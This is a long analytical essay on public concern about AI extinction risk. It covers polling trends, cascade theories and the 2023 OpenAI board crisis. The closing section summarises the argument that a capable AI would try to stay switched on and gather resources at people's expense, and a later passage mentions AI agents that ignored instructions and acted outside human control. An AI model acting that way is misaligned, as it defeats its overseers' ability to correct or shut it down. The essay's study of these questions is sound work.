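Between the winter and the spring, when GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared, people came to expect a larger and more harmful effect. The models require a previous answer from each person, so their trends begin in March and April, when opinion was at its lowest, which helps explain why opinion seems to improve over time. But only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered these questions. Many of those who answered in the spring had only just heard of it, and they may have been gloomier from the start.

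The method could also have missed a real effect of the news. It compares readers of different outlets, so if every newspaper reported the pause letter similarly, all readers could have become more worried together and the comparison would show no effect. The exposure scores rely on people's usual reading habits, not on articles they are known to have read. The search also left out AI articles that did not mention ChatGPT, possibly including reports of the extinction statement.

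Most importantly, the survey covered ChatGPT's influence on society but not extinction. Someone might expect ChatGPT to improve society and still fear what later systems could do, so the study is weak evidence about how people came to fear extinction. It does provide good evidence that Dutch readers did not simply adopt their newspaper's attitude to ChatGPT, and Kim and Jung found a similar gap between news and readers' comments in South Korea.

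### What an hour of argument changed

An article about ChatGPT may contain no argument about extinction, but the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard on 11 March 2026 heard about little else. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys.

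Their average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The average rise was 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard a little about the subject and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

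Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who barely knew them, and the two groups differed only afterwards. One would expect this if newcomers had little evidence of their own and gave great weight to the first detailed case they heard. In the Dutch study, by contrast, months of varied coverage had no measurable effect on opinion, perhaps because so little of it argued for a particular conclusion.

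The audience was far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be unusually easy to persuade of its thesis. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group and did not ask whether people used chatbots, so they could not compare the effect of argument with that of experience.

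### Herding, experience or older stories?

First-hand use of ChatGPT is the weakest of the three explanations for the public's answers, because too few people had used it and regular users were not clearly more worried.

Herding in response to the famous names of 2023 cannot explain the January figure either, because Monmouth ran its poll two months before the pause letter. People who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were also about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. When Monmouth asked the same question in April 2015, only 12% had heard a lot about such developments, but 44% were already worried, four-fifths of the January 2023 level.

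Films and novels about hostile machines are an obvious source of a fear that arises with so little news coverage. The polling firm Public First describes people as fearing that the darkest elements of science fiction will come true. But the 2015 poll came four months after Stephen Hawking's warning, so some of that older worry could have been an earlier case of people following a famous name. Monmouth did not ask people where they had got the idea, and some may have first considered the danger when the interviewer asked about it.

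News explains the increases after January better than use of ChatGPT does. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly around the time of the extinction statement. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey, found that many people recognised existential risks from AI, which the report said probably reflected how visible the subject had become. Timing alone cannot prove that news caused the increases, but hardly anyone had another way to learn what Hinton or Bengio thought.

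This evidence suggests that most people already had a vague fear of AI, perhaps from fiction. The news of 2023 seems to have revived that fear, as Kasperson and colleagues would expect. It also reported that respected people shared the fear. A pure informational cascade fits less well, because many people seem to have been worried already.

### The panel question that would decide it

A panel study could separate the three explanations by asking the same people in January and June 2023 to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. In June it would also ask whether they had used ChatGPT since January, which of the warnings they had heard about, and where they had first come across the idea. If people learned from using ChatGPT, estimates should have risen among new users who had heard none of the warnings. If they followed prominent people, estimates should have risen among those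 who had heard the warnings, whether or not they had used ChatGPT. If the fear came from fiction, people who first came across the idea there should have given high estimates in January and changed them little by June.

The panel would have to be large. The share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from about 6% in January to 18% in July, so a panel of 1,000 would include roughly 120 new users. The difference in the share of worried people between these new users and those who never tried ChatGPT would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With a panel of 10,000, the margin would be about three points.

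People who choose to try a chatbot differ from those who don't, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a chatbot and have a randomly chosen half use one for a week. Separately, they could show some people the extinction statement with its signatories, some the statement alone, and some the arguments without any names. If views changed more among people who saw the names than among those who saw the statement alone, that would be direct evidence of deference to the signatories. People who have never used a chatbot are becoming harder to find, and those who remain have lived through years of news about AI, so the results would show less about 2023 each year.

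## How deep and how lasting public concern was

If the alarm of 2023 was an informational cascade, it should have been easy to reverse. Pollsters have since asked Americans the same question about AI and extinction several times. The share who were concerned fell by about a fifth within 20 months and had almost fully recovered by spring 2026. Other questions suggest that the concern was widespread but shallow. Many people expressed it when a pollster raised the subject, but few worried much about AI day to day or ranked it among their most important political issues.

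### One question over three years

The series begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became news. YouGov asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the lowest reading. YouGov (2025) reported a rise the following summer, and YouGov (2026) reported the figure for spring 2026.

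| Date | People polled | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 (reworded repeat) | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% |

A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about five. The ten-point fall by late 2024 and the nine-point rise by 2026 are therefore too large to be chance. YouGov also recorded a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% by June, which is only just larger than chance would explain.

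People answering the first poll had just read that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity", which may make the poll look biased. After criticism, YouGov repeated the question a few days later without that introduction. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, yet the total was again 46%. In 2026 the question came at the end of a long questionnaire about deepfakes, lost jobs and military AI. Nobody has tested the effect of that order, but the 2023 repeat suggests that answers to this question do not depend much on what comes before it.

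A more serious limitation is that the series has no poll from before the pause letter. If 36% of Americans were already concerned in 2022, the fall to 36% means the surge had no lasting effect, as one would expect of a fragile cascade, but if only 20% were, most of the effect lasted. Monmouth's earlier polls suggest that the starting level was high, but their questions were worded differently, so their results can't be used as the baseline.

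The fall in concern fits the availability heuristic. Searches for existential risk from AI had dropped back by late 2023. YouGov put concern at 43% on 20 November that year, and it was lower still a year later. At the low point, however, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Cascade theory predicts that the least informed people hold the most changeable views, so it matters whether this group's concern had held steady since 2023. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge of AI, and the group may have consisted largely of enthusiasts who followed the subject closely.

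It is not clear why concern rose again in 2025. Over the same three months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, and more people became very concerned about deepfakes and dependence on technology. Some people may have used the extinction question to express a general dislike of AI. But the two did not always rise together. The negative share had already risen six points between December 2024 and March 2025, while concern about extinction barely moved.

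### Broader unease lasted longer

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results through June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults.

| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
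| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all the increase came in a single year, and none of it has reversed. The total held steady from 2023 to 2026 even though concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Many of the 52% who were concerned in 2026 therefore cannot have been concerned in 2023, so the steady total is weaker evidence against fragility than it seems.

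Pew's question also measures general unease, which can come from worries about jobs or privacy rather than extinction. In 2023 older people were the most uneasy about AI in daily life, but in YouGov's second April poll 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The two questions seem to identify different groups. Even polls about extinction differ on age, since Monmouth's earlier telephone poll found older people more worried.

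In the same YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Morning Consult had found almost no gap that month between users and non-users who had an opinion. Age may explain part of YouGov's gap, because younger people use AI more and were also more concerned about extinction from any cause.

In a third poll series, concern about AI fell and then recovered, much as it did on the extinction question. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Polls taken only in 2023 and 2026 would have shown almost no change.

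### Britain before and after

Unlike the American series, YouGov's British tracker has readings from before the surge. YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023. No other cause on the list gained support in the 15 months after February 2022. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

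The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime, however, stayed between 9% and 11%. Many people seem to have added AI to a list of three causes without thinking human extinction any more likely. Some may also have raised their estimate of the danger from AI, but by too little to change whether they expected extinction. Someone who went from a 1% chance to a 10% chance would still not call it likely. The surge therefore changed which dangers Britons thought of, and perhaps how seriously they took AI.

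Support for precautions rose more. In 2023, 64% wanted the government to prepare contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier. But 62% wanted plans for meteorites, so people evidently could support a plan without being greatly alarmed.

Americans gave a similar answer two years later. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens the question about causes, and 16% chose AI, which placed it fifth, behind an asteroid or meteor. Shortly before, 43% of Americans had said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The poll cannot extend the British series because the respondents were American.

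### How the wording changes the answer

Polls from 2023 differ widely on how frightened Americans were. The highest figures come from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), which describes a survey of voters that YouGov conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new group campaigning for AI regulation. The lowest come from Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults in April to check YouGov's results with different questions. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, just after the extinction statement appeared.

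| What people said in 2023 | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% of voters | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, August |
| Agree with the extinction statement | 70% of voters | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, August |
| Agree with the extinction statement | 59% of adults | Rethink Priorities, June |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% of adults | YouGov, April |
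| AI is somewhat or very likely to end the human race, with no date given | 44% of adults | YouGov, April |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% of adults | Rethink Priorities, April |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% of adults | Rethink Priorities, April |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% of adults | Rethink Priorities, April |

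These answers are mostly compatible. Agreeing that something "could eventually" happen commits a person to very little, while a ten-year deadline excludes anyone who thinks the danger is real but distant. Someone could truthfully give the first five answers and none of the last three, so no single figure measures how much people believed in the danger.

"Concerned" is especially ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to describe how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In YouGov's second April poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so some of the 46% who said the same about AI must have meant very little by it.

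Naming a danger also seems to create some of the concern that polls record. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 46% about AI doing so. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity, so the general figure should be the highest. YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the broader category that contains it. The availability heuristic offers a similar explanation, because a named cause brings films and news stories to mind. YouGov found the same pattern in 2026, when 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 45% were concerned that AI would.

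Wording can also change how hopeful people sound. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities left out that description, offered a wider choice of answers, and found that 48% expected more good than harm. Answers to policy questions vary less. YouGov randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause, and support was between 57% and 61% for each. Support was 51% when Rethink Priorities included a neutral option.

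In June, Rethink Priorities asked adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said zero. The public's median was three times the 5% that AI researchers gave, so the public had not simply adopted the experts' number. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who give a percentage may not understand what it implies.

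### Signs of a shallow consensus

Kuran and Sunstein describe a consensus that is wide but weakly held. If public concern about AI fits that description, polls should find large majorities for mild statements and small minorities when people have to choose between dangers. People should also rarely think about the subject unprompted, and their answers to related questions should be inconsistent. The polls on AI show all of this to some degree.

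In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about negative effects of AI, of any kind. By early June the figure was 68%. Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared between those dates, yet a randomly chosen adult in June had only a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in April (50% would mean no change). The informational cascade model predicts a change this small, but the result would be the same if people weren't paying attention.

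Even in 2026, fewer people were very concerned about extinction than about other harms from AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for deepfakes and 45% for lost jobs. The lowest figure among the 15 other harms on the list was 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases. When YouGov let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

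Political priorities give the clearest evidence. An issue can have low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues, even when nearly everyone says it worries them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

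These figures imply that about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting AI to kill everyone hardly affected whether a person treated it as a political priority. Some voters who expected extinction may have thought it was far off or that no politician could prevent it, but people who firmly believed their children would probably die this way would surely have ranked AI higher.

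Other answers seem hard to reconcile. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, most thought AI likely to destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. A machine less intelligent than people could still do terrible damage, for example if someone gave it control of weapons, but Hinton and Bengio described a different danger.

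Shallow agreement can also come from pressure to conform. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, since people may disguise their own opinion but have less reason to lie about other people's. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. If people had been pretending to be alarmed, the share who reported the view should have been higher than the guesses. It was lower, but respondents may simply have overestimated their neighbours' fear, so this is only weak evidence against a reputational cascade among the general public in the spring of 2023.

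### How changeable opinions can produce a steady total

A poll that gives the same total every year does not show that individuals have kept the same opinion. Suppose 28% of people are firmly concerned about extinction, 36% are firmly unconcerned, and the remaining 36% have no real view and answer at random in each poll. Half of this last group will say they are concerned, so every poll will find 46% concerned, even though 18% of the population will change their answer between any two polls.

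Only repeated interviews with the same people can show this. The correlation between two sets of answers is 1 if everybody keeps the same position and about 0 if everybody answers at random. In the example it is 0.64. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) happens to report the same figure for Americans asked in early 2026, and again about four months later, what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. The share expecting a negative effect barely changed, falling from 42% to 39%.

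The match with the example is only rough, because Annenberg offered five answers and some people will have changed their minds for good reasons. The question also did not mention extinction, on which opinions are probably less settled. But the result counts against the idea that most people make up their answers about AI on the spot. Respondents' opinions were nearly as consistent as their reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66.

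### What persistence can and cannot show

Public concern survived a great deal of contrary evidence, which is evidence against a fragile cascade. Prominent scientists called the fear absurd, searches for the subject fell, and the American government revoked its main response. In the simplest informational model, much less than this would have ended the agreement, yet concern about extinction stayed above three-quarters of its April 2023 level. This fits better with Weinberg's remark that people are hard to "unscare", and with the view that people had learned something lasting about AI.

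The weakness of this case is that companies kept releasing more capable AI models, and each release or warning could have renewed the concern. Suppose 35% of people are always concerned, and each alarming event adds ten percentage points, an effect that halves every six months. Concern would be 45% just after the first event, 37.5% a year later, and 47.5% if a second event then occurred. These invented numbers resemble YouGov's, including the dip, although no single event in the example has a lasting effect. YouGov's results are therefore at least as consistent with repeated alarms as with one lasting change of mind.

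Polling from autumn 2026 gives some support to the idea of repeated alarms. After warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, Quinnipiac University found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure cannot be compared with YouGov's 45% because Quinnipiac's wording was softer, and 52% said they were more worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. But the same month YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a rapid rise in concern, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found concern well above its 2023 level among liberals, though not among conservatives. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of new warnings.

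Continued concern does not prove that the first shift was well founded. Someone might have become worried in April 2023 only because famous people were, and still be worried in 2026 because she had since read about AI agents that ignored their instructions. She would give the same answer in both polls but have a much better reason for the second. The fall in 2024 does not prove that the first shift was baseless either, since people can forget a real danger when nobody mentions it.

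A long period without striking new models or famous warnings would test whether public concern rests on lasting evidence, in which case it should survive, or depends on reminders, in which case it should keep falling. The closest example so far is the period between the surge and late 2024, when concern fell by ten points. But companies released new models during those months too, and concern had started to recover by the following summer, so nobody knows how far it would have fallen.

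## What the OpenAI board crisis did to concern about AI

YouGov's polls show concern about extinction fading and recovering over many months. Under cascade models, a fragile agreement should also break quickly when something discredits it. The nearest thing to such a shock in 2023 was the crisis at OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in November and agreed to reinstate him within five days. In YouGov's poll that week, Americans were slightly less concerned about extinction than in April. But the poll was taken too early to capture any effect of Altman's reinstatement, and people learned almost nothing from the crisis about what AI could do.

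### From the dismissal to the return

The board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman would leave. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples and mentioned no danger from AI. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

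Within two days they had replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman. On Monday more than 500 employees signed a letter telling the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. Sutskever had changed sides and now wanted Altman back.

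Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, according to PBS. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board that also included D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

As with the open letters of the spring, each new name on the staff letter made it safer to sign and more awkward to refuse. Employees also had jobs and shares to protect. The number of signatures therefore shows that the staff wanted the company to survive, but not what they privately thought about extinction risk.

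### How far safety was involved

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concern about the pace of development. The lawyers blamed a breakdown of trust, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But they reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI never released the full report.

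The former directors also described a loss of trust, but they connected it to safety. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, and its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", as Marketing AI Institute reported. He also called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

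McCauley told jurors at the trial in May 2026 that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said this mattered because the stakes for AI safety were about to become much higher, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

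Two complaints concerned safety procedures directly. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it needed none. Sutskever included the complaint about the review in his memo, but testified that he had heard it second-hand from Murati and did not know whether the review had taken place. The other complaint was that an early version of GPT-4 was tested in India without approval from the company's safety board. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, attributes the test to someone at Microsoft, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls it one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

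Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI on Musk's claims, but its verdict did not settle why the board had acted.

These accounts are compatible if the directors cared about honesty partly because they could not supervise a dangerous technology without it. None of them suggests that the board had discovered a new danger. During the crisis, a rumour spread that a system called Q*, which could do school mathematics, had alarmed the directors. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentions both the rumour and reports refuting it.

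### Why the crisis looked like a test

The public knew little of this in November 2023, and many commentators assumed that the directors had acted out of fear of AI. The Star's *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI’s undoing* (2023) described Altman as "ousted seemingly for advancing too fast and too far". Shear's appointment made this assumption more believable, because in September he had said he wanted to cut the pace of AI development from "10 to a two". The Daily Beast quoted that remark, blamed the directors' ideology and dismissed misconduct as an explanation. The later testimony is mostly about Altman's conduct and does not support the Daily Beast's account.

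The directors' defeat then looked like a defeat for everyone who had warned about extinction. Kevin Roose, whose conversation with Bing's chatbot had helped start the year's alarm, wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost," in a column carried by Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company a year earlier. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Gizmodo wrote in *After OpenAI's Blowup* that AI safety had "flunked its first big test", but acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew the board's reasons.

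The crisis also came at a good time for a test of cascade models, just after official activity had peaked with President Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. An executive who signed a warning in the spring had looked responsible, but after 22 November the same executive risked looking like an ally of directors who had nearly destroyed their own company. If people had been voicing alarm to win approval, some of them should have stopped.

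### What the November poll can show

On Monday 20 November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults its usual question about AI ending the human race. It found 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%. The total in April had been 46% of 20,810 people. If both were simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989) = 0.0116,

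or 1.16 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 2.3 points, so a three-point fall would be more than chance usually produces.

However, YouGov weights its answers to make the sample resemble the population, which adds error. The fall would be within the margin of error if weighting raised the variance by about three-quarters, which is roughly the increase implied by the margin of nearly four points on YouGov's smaller polls. YouGov also rounds each percentage, so the unrounded fall could be from one to five points even before sampling error. The drop in the total is therefore of borderline statistical significance.

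The rise in the share who were not at all concerned, from 17% to 23%, is much clearer. It is about six times the standard error for simple random samples. Fewer people had no opinion, and among those who gave one, the share who were concerned fell from 53% to 48%. So Americans probably became somewhat less worried between April and November, mainly because more of them were not concerned at all.

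The crisis need not have caused any of this decline, because only the last three of the 231 days between the two polls came after Altman's dismissal. Concern later fell to 36%, about 20 months after the April poll. If it had fallen steadily from April to that later poll, it would have been at 42% on 20 November, almost exactly what YouGov found, though the actual decline may not have been steady.

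YouGov also conducted the poll before the dispute was settled. On 20 November the directors still controlled OpenAI, and "Team Leviathan" had not yet lost. Some people may have thought that the board had seen something frightening. The social amplification framework predicts that such signs of disorder raise concern, while a backlash against the directors would lower it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. YouGov next measured concern on the same scale a year later, too late to isolate the effect of the defeat.

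### What executives and campaigners said afterwards

Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, listed three priorities in a message OpenAI published on his return. The first included safety research, and he promised to invest further in "full-stack safety efforts". He had good reason to reassure employees and regulators, so the message is poor evidence of what he believed. It does suggest that the leader of an AI company still benefited from sounding concerned about safety, though "safety" is a much milder word than "extinction".

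Each side interpreted the crisis to fit its existing view. People who were already alarmed about AI often found new reasons for alarm. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, thought it was bad that the board had proved unable to dismiss Altman, according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, argued that nobody could trust companies to regulate themselves when "even their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted". Critics of extinction warnings treated the crisis as proof that such warnings did harm.

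Executives and investors do seem to have turned against the alarm about AI. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* reported in May 2024, when Sutskever left OpenAI, that all of Altman's competitors had embraced his belief in releasing AI quickly. According to OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, the industry's promises of prosperity drowned out warnings of catastrophe that year. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones and that the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024.

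This is what a weakening reputational cascade would look like, but there are other explanations. Companies were competing for large sums, and had kept training larger models while their leaders were signing warnings. Axios also wrote that extinction scenarios had come to seem far-fetched as people got used to the limits of AI tools, which would be a response to evidence rather than to disapproval. Quotations are poor evidence here because a reputational cascade that breaks should leave people silent, and nobody appears to have counted how often signatories mentioned extinction before and after the crisis.

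### Governments carried on

The European Union's AI Act allows a different kind of before-and-after comparison. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the foundation models behind products such as ChatGPT and wanted codes of conduct instead. The dispute began before the crisis, and Euractiv had reported on 10 November that it put the whole law at risk, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

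Supporters of binding rules quickly used the crisis to argue for them. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, drew the same lesson, and neither of them mentioned extinction.

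The three governments did not immediately give way. On 27 November, Fortune (2023) still described the law as "faltering in the home stretch". The final negotiations lasted 37 hours and ended on 8 December with binding duties for large models (Breton, 2023, *The European AI Act is here!*). Parliament had wanted such duties before the board dismissed Altman, so the crisis may have helped its negotiators or made no difference, but it clearly did not destroy support for regulation.

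The new safety institutes also kept growing. The US Commerce Department named its institute's leaders in February 2024, and NIST (2024), the federal standards agency that houses the institute, described a supporting consortium of more than 200 organisations. By the following spring, the UK's AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and begun testing advanced models before their release. Both governments had announced their institutes before the crisis, so this growth is only weak evidence that officials were still afraid.

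### Was it a fair test of fragility?

An informational cascade can survive reassuring public news. In the earlier worked example, such news breaks the cascade only if people think it is right more than about 57% of the time. If they think it is less reliable than that, even a person whose own signal is reassuring still believes the warning is more likely right than not, so she endorses it.

The dispute over whether Altman had been candid could have changed what people thought of OpenAI's directors, or of the idea that a nonprofit board can restrain a company. It did not show whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Concern about AI could therefore have survived the crisis intact whether it came from an informational cascade or from good evidence.

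The crisis was a better test of a reputational cascade, but only among people who cared what executives and investors thought of them. Members of the public who told YouGov that they feared AI had little to lose when Altman returned. The record is consistent with people in Silicon Valley voicing less concern to protect their reputations, and with little sudden change among the public, but nobody measured either well enough to confirm it.

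A proper test of the informational model would need major news about the danger itself. For example, a prominent early signatory might publicly withdraw the warning and explain a technical mistake, or researchers might show that a feared behaviour does not occur. Pollsters would need to question the same people before and after the news, and ask whether they had heard it. Suppose answers correlated at 0.64 between waves, as in Annenberg's panel. Before any allowance for weighting, the margin of error on a change in concern would then be about 1.8 points for a panel of 2,000 people, compared with 3.1 for two separate samples of 2,000.

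Testing the reputational model requires comparing what executives and AI researchers say publicly with what they say anonymously. Grace and colleagues had finished an anonymous survey of AI researchers only weeks before the crisis, which gave a baseline for that group. If a repeat of the survey in December 2023 had found the same private estimates while public warnings fell sharply, that would have been strong evidence that reputation governed what people were willing to say.

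## Did opinion converge or split into camps?

An informational cascade should draw everyone towards one view. AI researchers and campaigners did not converge in 2023, and most of the camps that quarrelled that year had formed before the surge. After the OpenAI crisis, people on each side of the argument about AI found support for what they already believed. American voters also disagreed, but hardly along party lines. By 2026 the parties' voters had come to differ over how serious the danger is, although people within each party still disagreed with one another nearly as often as with people in the other party.

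### How to tell a consensus from two camps

A single cascade should leave every group with the same view and few open dissenters. Local cascades should leave people agreeing with their own group but disagreeing with other groups. Kasperson and colleagues expect much the same once a risk becomes a political issue. People who judge the evidence independently can disagree for years, but striking news should usually shift their views in the same direction.

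One way to compare these outcomes is to calculate how often two randomly chosen people disagree. If a share p of one group and a share q of another are alarmed, two members of the first group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two people from different groups disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If a single cascade leaves 90% of both groups alarmed, any two people disagree 18% of the time. If local cascades leave 90% of one group alarmed and 10% of the other, two members of the same group still disagree 18% of the time, but people from different groups disagree 82% of the time.

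### Three camps in 2023

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes the main quarrel as one between researchers in "AI safety", who focus on the risk of losing control of machines more capable than people, and researchers in "AI ethics", who focus on the harms of present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. Häggström, a mathematician, works mostly on safety, so he is not a neutral observer.

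He sets out the safety camp's argument. People can build machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to gain power, and may do so soon. Unless developers make sure such a machine shares human values, it may pursue other goals. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so the machine would probably try to do both, even at people's expense. Hinton called this possibility "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he said those also needed urgent action. The camp disagreed on a remedy. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite halt, Hinton thought even a pause was impossible, and Altman kept training models.

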